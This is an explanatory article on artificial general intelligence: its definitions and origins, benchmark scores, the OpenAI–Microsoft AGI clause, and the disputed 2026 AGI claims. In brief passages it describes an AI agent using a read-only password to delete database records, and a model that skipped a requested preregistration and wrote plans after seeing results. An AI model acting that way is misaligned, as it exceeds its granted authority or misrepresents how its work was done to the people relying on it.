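# Artificial general intelligence: what it means, whether current AI leads to it, and the risk of handing it defence, weapons and propaganda

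## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. It differs from narrow AI, which handles one kind of job, and from superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has settled where AGI begins, but the term still affects contracts, investment and public policy. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested that AGI had arrived or was close with its model Astra. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* compares that claim with older uses of the term.

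### Models, agents and levels of ability

Generative AI refers to models that learn from large data sets how to produce text, images, computer code or actions. A large language model (LLM) is a generative model that first learns to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to follow the opening of a passage. Developers usually train it further with human feedback and rewards for correct results, until it answers questions and follows instructions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that predicting the next word, though it sounds like a narrow skill, is an unusual one because good predictions take considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

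An AI agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, that let it take many steps toward a goal. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies the tools, the instructions and often a place to keep notes. A chatbot can explain why a program fails, while an agent can also open the files, change the code, run the tests, read the errors and try again.

Narrow AI can be far better than any person at its one job. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, at chess. But *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) pointed out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. Breadth is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and Agüera y Arcas considers the first language models general, though they were barely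 articulate. AGI in the sense used here requires both breadth and human-level ability. Superintelligence means a higher level of ability, still measured against people. OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, for example, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether a machine is conscious.

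### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. The paper considered how the balance of power would change if factories could build weapons without workers. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that are at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in work such as running a mine or factory, piloting an aeroplane, analysing intelligence or planning a battle.

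Some later quotations of Gubrud's definition leave out its reference to the military. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the phrase as "any phase of operations", omitting "industrial or military" without marking the cut. Military use was central to Gubrud's argument. He wrote that people limit the scale of armies and of arms production because they tire, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". Once computers replaced them, he argued, a state would have a war machine that it could order into action at once and that would not object. He expected this to follow from advanced AI even if nanotechnology failed to develop.

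The name spread through a separate coinage. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who is now at Google DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Accounts of the dates differ. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" for the suggestion and 2005 for the book, while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give 2001 and 2007. Both accounts agree that the coinage was independent of Gubrud's, and Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The editors had also considered "strong AI", but disliked it because it implied that everyone else's systems were "weak" and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

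The term "artificial general intelligence" was also a criticism of other AI research. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes it as an attempt to return the field to its first goal after years of work on single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" that divided colleagues into those who did meaningful work and those who did not. She adds that many of the supposedly minor projects later helped advance machine intelligence.

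### What each definition counts

Cognitive definitions compare a machine with a person, ability by ability. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors defined AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from test results. As Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, summarises their findings, the models they examined had a jagged profile, strong where a task leans on knowledge and critically weak at storing long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues work from ten faculties:

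- perception, generation, attention, learning and memory
- reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others

Their comparison group is adults with at least an upper secondary education, but "human level" refers to different people even within this family. The lowest AGI level in an earlier DeepMind scheme, Levels of AGI (2023), requires only that a system match or somewhat outperform an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks.

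The restriction to "non-physical" tasks came later. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car, and a test often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots kept failing at laundry and doorknobs, and Mitchell says the common definitions dropped physical tasks. That left roughly the work a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

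Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could lack a whole human faculty and still qualify if it did enough paid work better than people. The definition does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and it does not exclude physical labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses similar wording but requires only performance "at or above human level".

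The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks new to it, rather than how well it performs. By this definition, a skill that took a vast amount of training is weak evidence of intelligence, however impressive the results. The idea is older than computing. Legg and Hutter quote a psychologist's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. Anyone who ranks the child higher because it adapts faster, even though it makes more mistakes, is using a measure close to Chollet's.

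### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about 70 definitions and summarised them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." In their mathematical version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. The reward represents the goal, because explaining a goal in words would require the agent to understand language, which even a clever dog does not.

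Their example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, "one" is right half the time and "none" or "two" a quarter of the time each, so the best policy is always to guess one. If someone has weighted the coins, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess. A full measure sums an agent's success over every such environment:

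$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule that takes the history so far and chooses the next action. $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and $\mu$ is one of them.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no single environment can swamp the sum.
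- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much.

The cap on total reward also affects how the definition treats patience. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. The first leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Which is better depends on how much later rewards matter, and Legg and Hutter did not want a definition with an adjustable setting for that. With a fixed total, the way each environment spreads its rewards over time determines how much early and late rounds count.

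The measure does not use human ability as a reference point. It covers agents from the simplest reactive program to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. The measure can't be calculated exactly in practice, because no general procedure computes $K$ and nobody can run an agent through infinitely many environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) describes summing over a smaller set of environments, which would make the measure more practical. Both versions place an agent on a scale, but neither defines a score at which AGI starts.

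### The definition in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early backer, needed to specify when AGI had been reached, because their partnership gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until then. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording from 2019 onward. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague for a contract. According to documents reported by the news site The Information in December 2024, the companies had agreed in 2023 that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test measures profit rather than cognitive ability, so a narrow product would pass if it were profitable enough, and a highly capable system that its owner gave away would fail.

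In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until the panel had done so. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also takes the quoted phrase as an apparent reference to it. This is an inference, because the announcement never mentions AGI, but dates have replaced AGI as the trigger in the published terms.

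### One system, several verdicts

Imagine a system that writes software superbly but retains nothing it learned yesterday.

| Definition | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | No | Memory is one of the required abilities, and skill at coding does not make up for its absence. |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Unclear | Software is a small part of paid work. The answer is yes only if the system, or the programs it writes, can do most of the rest better than people. |
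| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Unclear | Its coding skill proves little. What matters is how quickly it masters an unfamiliar task within a day. |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | No yes or no, only a score | It forfeits reward in every environment where yesterday's lessons pay. |
| Profit (the 2023 agreement) | Yes, if it can earn enough | Forgetting matters only if it costs sales. |

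Even the firm "no" in the first row becomes less firm if an engineer gives the system a file where it writes down each day's lessons and which it reads the next morning. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that, awkwardly, a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

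### Is the term worth keeping?

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that abilities can work against each other. For example, young children learn fast partly because their minds are still changing, but they plan badly for the same reason. She regards AGI as a marketing slogan.

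Aguilera Briones objects on different grounds. The leading definitions measure different quantities, so better evidence about machines may not settle the matter. When Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in the model GPT-4, the two sides largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. Decades earlier, the philosopher W. B. Gallie had described terms of this kind, which people use to praise as well as describe. Competent speakers therefore keep disputing them however much evidence comes in. Aguilera Briones then considered the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and found that only a definition based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on a psychological profile or on learning efficiency did not, and the economic ones could not settle it without evidence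 that the systems replace workers. According to the same paper, DeepMind's scale puts the leading language models at its first level, "Emerging AGI", and reserves the usual sense of the term for a higher level that no public system had reached. The paper acknowledges that a single author chose and scored the definitions, so the exercise illustrates the problem but does not measure its size. The example of the forgetful programmer above shows the same difficulty without relying on scores.

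A vague term can still describe a direction, however. No one can say at what population a village becomes a town, but people can still tell that a place is growing. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence will ever be totally general, but replies that some systems are more general than others. Sarma and colleagues provide some evidence that the direction is clear despite the ambiguity. Forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions, although the predicted dates are decades apart. They also find that experts who share a definition and the same data still disagree, so clearer wording would not end the argument.

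The reply works for research and planning, where a direction is often enough, but it doesn't help a court or regulator decide whether a threshold has been met. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks no regulation can fit all the definitions. The history of the Microsoft clause supports his view. The two companies had every incentive to be precise, yet they tried using a sum of money as the test, then a panel, and then gave up on the concept.

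### Capability, autonomy and authority

Much of the fear about AGI concerns machines that act on their own, but the definitions mix three properties that can occur separately in practice. Capability is what a system can do. Autonomy is acting without supervision. Authority is permission to act, which people grant through a law, an order, a password or a physical connection to equipment.

Capability, autonomy and authority do not always occur together. A thermostat has autonomy, and authority over a boiler, but almost no capability. A language model that can plan a difficult operation as well as a surgeon is very capable, but it may do nothing until someone asks, and the surgeon decides what happens to the patient. A bank that lets a crude scoring program reject loan applications has given authority to a system far less capable than a person. An agent that receives a password for reading a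 database and uses it to delete records is capable and unsupervised, but not authorised to delete them.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it must be autonomous. OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous" systems, and Goertzel and Pennachin's book refers to "autonomous self-control". Sarma and colleagues at RAND deliberately define AGI by task performance and leave out autonomous pursuit of goals. A machine that could do any job but acted only on instruction would therefore be AGI by RAND's definition but arguably not by OpenAI's. Burnell and colleagues caution that testing a system's abilities does not show how it will tend to behave, such as how readily it takes risks, and this applies to both definitions.

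None of the definitions includes authority, and no test of a machine could detect it, because it depends on what people have decided. Gubrud's war machine needed both computers good enough to run it and a government willing to build it and give it orders. Armed forces can give that kind of authority to a system far short of AGI or withhold it from one that meets every definition.

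## How can one tell whether a system is AGI, and has it arrived?

Tests can measure a system's capability, though not its authority, and researchers have been proposing tests of machine intelligence since 1950. None has won general acceptance, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a comparison by the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal. The best known is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass as a person in typed conversation. For decades people considered that nearly impossible and a strong sign of AGI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* By 2025 researchers were running the game with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in five-minute conversations, which reveal little about whether a system can learn a new job or remember what happened last week. Newer methods compare a system with people on separate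 abilities, or put it into an unfamiliar situation.

### Performance and breadth

Google DeepMind's 2023 paper Levels of AGI rates a system separately on performance and breadth. Burnell and colleagues describe both as matters of degree, with human ability as the reference point. Deep Blue would rate near the top for performance but count as narrow, while a chatbot that gives passable answers about law, cooking and plumbing would count as general but rate much lower for performance. Under this scheme, anyone who claims that a system is AGI has to say which level they mean.

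Systems with uneven abilities are hard to classify. A model that proves theorems better than most mathematicians but forgets yesterday's conversation fits several levels at once, and evaluators have to decide which tasks count before they can assign it a level.

### The ten-part score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its tasks on intelligence tests for people. It follows Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. The paper gives each of ten broad abilities a tenth of the total score, so that breadth counts for more than excelling in one subject. A score of 100% means AGI.

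| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

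Each row's score is the sum of smaller scores. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people think, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone. GPT-5 scored 7, with full marks for deduction, understanding others and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. The zero for memory storage covers tasks such as recalling the gist of a story later, or sticking to a user's correction over time without a reminder. On retrieval, both models produced ideas fluently but scored zero for avoiding invented facts.

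The framework specifies the kinds of task to test, not a fixed list of questions, and anyone can assess a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Developers therefore can't just train a model on the answers, though two examiners might well give the same model different marks. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score measures "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", leaves out physical skills, and does not directly predict which jobs machines will take over.

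The 57% score is old for this field. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appear to be no published scores for any model released in 2026.

### How averaging changes the score

Adding up ten marks lets strengths pay for weaknesses, and GPT-5's perfect mathematics makes up for its absent memory. In Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, this is the main objection to the score. Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on one another, so that a system which fails completely at one of them is not general, whatever its average. The power mean, a family of averages, makes it possible to vary how much a strength can compensate:

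$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

- $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, in per cent, and $n$ is the number of abilities, here ten.
- $p$ is the exponent. The lower it is, the more a weak ability pulls down the result.

At $p=1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. GPT-5's scores of 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 add up to 570, so the average is 57%. At $p=0.5$ the square roots of the scores are averaged (about 7.0), and squaring that average gives about 49%. As $p$ approaches 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, which is zero because GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage.

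The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 57.1%, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 39%. With a score of 30% on memory storage, the two averages would be 60% and 54%, so nearly all the gap between them comes from one ability.

Fourati averages the results over every $p$ from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single exponent, and replaces zeros with one millionth so that the calculation works. On this measure GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. The calculation starts from an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. The paper's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of zero because of the one-millionth floor, not because the model remembered anything.

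In support, Fourati notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18%, depending on the version, on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This agreement is weak evidence, because the two percentages count different things and a different range of exponents would have produced another number. The strict versions also fit some people poorly. A person with profound amnesia who could store nothing new would have a geometric mean of zero, yet most of us would hesitate to call that person's intelligence zero. A stronger point is that the marks for each ability are already averages. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, so Fourati treats even 24% as an upper bound.

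Each of these averages reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do, so the choice of exponent affects how close a system seems to AGI but not whether it counts as AGI.

### Comparing systems with a sample of people

The protocol that Burnell and colleagues proposed at DeepMind in March 2026 does away with the total. It has three steps.

1. Test the system on many tasks for each of ten mental faculties. The tasks should be held out, meaning that they stay private so that no model can have met the answers in training, and an outside party should check both the tasks and the results.
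2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults.
3. For each faculty, work out what share of those people the system beats. The ten results form a cognitive profile.

A system that falls below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks. The authors think a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. Their strictest profile is the 99th percentile on every faculty, and even then they would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

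Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is harder than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do it. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, but more than half of the sample would still fail unless the faculties were perfectly correlated. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still perform better overall than most of the people it was compared with.

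Burnell and colleagues list several ways the measurements could mislead. A model can give very different results when it repeats the same task, and a test meant to measure attention may partly measure something else. They leave speed out of the ten faculties because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of their score.

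The protocol is still a plan. The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems, and good tests did not exist for several faculties when the paper was published. To fill the gaps, Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 measures something closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The test consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things, and then plan how to reach that goal.

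The human standard comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not pick for their skill at puzzles. For each level, the standard is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed that level. People can solve all the games. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the leading AI systems scored below 1% when the test launched.

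GPT-6 Astra then got very different results on the same games in two harnesses. It scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context. In that harness, the model's hidden reasoning carries over between requests, and software condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. The harness mattered more than the amount of thinking. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than its best result in the Standard harness. The article also objects to a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two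 models took the test under different conditions.

The adapter is arguably the closer match to how the human players worked, because people don't lose their train of thought between moves. And if people will use the whole system, as Burnell and colleagues maintain, its built-in memory should count. The Standard harness, however, tests whether a model can pick out what is worth keeping on its own, and it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. ARC Prize publishes both figures but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra has not done.

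The efficiency result is harder to discount. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved. In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote compact notes in an improvised algebra, recording where objects were and which moves had to come next. The 99.9% run was expensive, though. It cost $18,817, while ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost well under a cent per game as electricity.

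ARC Prize calls the results a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of what people do.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, as quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He was more guarded in remarks quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He went further in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of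 the chipmaker Nvidia, a major partner of OpenAI, posted "AGI has arrived."

Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted a few days later. The society itself compared Astra with proposals from Turing's imitation game onward. It could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for a test of whether a machine can originate something its designers cannot explain. Astra had not been directly tested on several other proposed dimensions. The available results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, in which an agent completes multi-step business workflows across several applications.

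The society also warned against pooling the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof and Astra then helped to formalise and check it, so even if the proof holds, Astra did not discover it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, answered Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He did not dismiss the model itself, writing in an early reaction that multiple reports pointed to "a genuine advance", as quoted by gleem on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*.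 He referred to ten quite different tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage as a standard for AGI. Success on at least eight would be strong evidence that a system is general.

Forrester, a research firm, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He and 32 co-authors defined AGI by the standard of a well-educated adult, but several of the ten tasks look to Forrester more like superintelligence. The complaint is fair, since a well-educated adult doesn't have to be exceptional at anything. But it does little to support Huang, because nobody has published a score for Astra on the easier standard either.

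Other critics used different standards. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought OpenAI's own definition exposed serious flaws in the claims. Both spoke to Information Age for its article *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree*.

There were also doubts about the scores. An early draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the published version gave 99.9%, according to Live Science. Both figures are in ARC Prize's results, for maximum and high reasoning effort, so OpenAI may have just switched to the better one. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford University, saw the change as a sign of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under slightly different settings to get the highest score. A definition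 of AGI has more to do with what a system can do reliably than with its best result.

### "Jagged AGI" in November

Two months later, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked in his newsletter One Useful Thing whether a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2 from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was AGI. Unlike Brockman and Huang, he began by defining AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He conceded that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which the computer is only one part of the work. He concluded that the model was "almost" AGI, or what he calls Jagged AGI.

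Mollick gave the model difficult jobs with very short prompts. It worked out how to control a small USB keyboard for which he could find no public instructions, and wrote six games for it. When he asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and designed a service that would tell equipment sales staff about parks and water projects before bidding opened. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of his MBA students had produced it. He stopped before any customers paid, so he never learned whether the model could run the business.

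In its research paper, the model found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1 and fell about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the design was clever and, on a first reading, better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper ran to 182 pages because the model responded to every criticism by adding another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister the study by publicly committing to its methods in advance, but it did not, and it wrote some of the plans after seeing earlier results.

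These are one person's judgements on tasks he picked himself, with no human competitors, and no human fully checked the paper. They still suggest how the gaps are changing. Mollick found few of the simple errors that made earlier models easy to catch. The failures were in taste and judgement. The model had missed them, but could often fix them in minutes once he pointed them out.

The claims have since gone beyond AGI. On 22 November 2026 Elon Musk announced on X that "undeniable superintelligence" had arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). Two days earlier an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Musk named no model in his post and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, replied that there was still no car that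 can drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Both could be right about the facts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it stands, would be an extraordinary feat in one field, while superintelligence as most people define it covers nearly all fields.

### Which definitions do the systems of late 2026 meet?

The strongest current systems include Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Fable 5.2 leads a widely used index of model performance, where it overtook Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

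| Definition or standard | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Emerging AGI", the lowest level on DeepMind's 2023 scale | Met | The leading language models already count as Emerging AGI |
| A well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | GPT-5 failed in 2025, and no newer scores have appeared |
| Above the human median on ten faculties (Burnell and colleagues) | Untested | Good tests were missing for several faculties |
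| Any human skill, learned as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not met | Astra passed one family of games, and only with OpenAI's adapter |
| Most experts, most computer tasks (Mollick) | Nearly met | One expert's trials of Fable 5.2 |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown | Incomplete results, with few direct comparisons with workers |
| Any phase of industrial or military operations (Gubrud) | Not met | Physical work |

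Newer systems haven't been tested against the well-educated adult, and the result could go either way. Memory storage lowered GPT-5's total the most, and newer systems have harnesses that keep notes for them. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by 37 points between the two harnesses, which suggests that a model's handling of its own notes was still a weak point in September. But keeping a plan in mind during a game is a different skill from remembering a story after a delay, so the game scores can't replace the missing ones.

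GDPval is OpenAI's own measure of performance on professional tasks, yet the company reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra at launch, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) observed. The independent firm Artificial Analysis ran a version with tasks from 44 occupations, and Astra ranked well below its predecessor's position, according to Live Science. OpenAI did report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than the previous Astra on a successor to GDPval, but that gain is not a comparison with human professionals. On a test of financial analysis with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An employer would also want to know how often it failed on the other 37.5%,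 and how often human analysts get the same questions wrong.

Ramez Naam's essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. He concludes that AI's performance on real work is impressive but falls far short of what benchmark-based forecasts implied, because real work is messier than tasks that a computer can mark. This evidence suggests that no current system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, even if physical labour is excluded.

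Current systems fall short of AGI most clearly in physical labour. PYMNTS reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, but sorting parts is only one factory job. Gubrud's 1997 definition requires machines that can do essentially every factory job that now needs a human mind, as well as military work such as planning a battle.

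## Are current generative systems a path to AGI?

Larger models and longer training might close the gaps that keep current systems short of AGI, or the gaps might come from the way generative models work. Sarma and colleagues call this arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They separate the question of whether more computing power will keep bringing gains from the question of whether such gains, however large, would ever add up to general intelligence. Large language models drafted most of their report, and the researchers directed, checked and revised the work.

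### The argument for yes

The case for the generative path has four premises.

1. Performance rises predictably with the computing power and data that go into training, and nobody has shown where this must stop.
2. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has added reasoning to what models learn by predicting text.
3. AI agents now do part of AI research, so they can help to find whatever is still missing.
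4. Nothing that AGI requires lies beyond the reach of these methods.

If all four hold, AGI can be reached by building more machines of the current kind and steadily improving them, without inventing a new kind. Most critics accept much of the first three and dispute the fourth.

The first premise comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fitted to the results of many training runs. The simplest version is

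$$L=a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

- $L$ is the model's error when it predicts text.
- $C$ is the computing power used in training.
- $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants estimated from the data. A larger $\alpha$ means that the error falls faster.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05. Each doubling of computing power then lowers the error by about 3.4%, so halving the error takes about a million times as much computing power. But Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power behind leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold a year, a millionfold increase would take less than nine years.

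The law describes errors in predicting text, which are only loosely connected to what a model can do. Exam results are more direct evidence. GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, in 2020, and by 2024 several models exceeded 86%, close to human experts' score of about 90%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, OpenAI's o1 scored roughly 8% and Gemini 3 Pro later scored 37%. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now get near-maximum scores within months on tests meant to last for years, so each exam is useful for only a short time.

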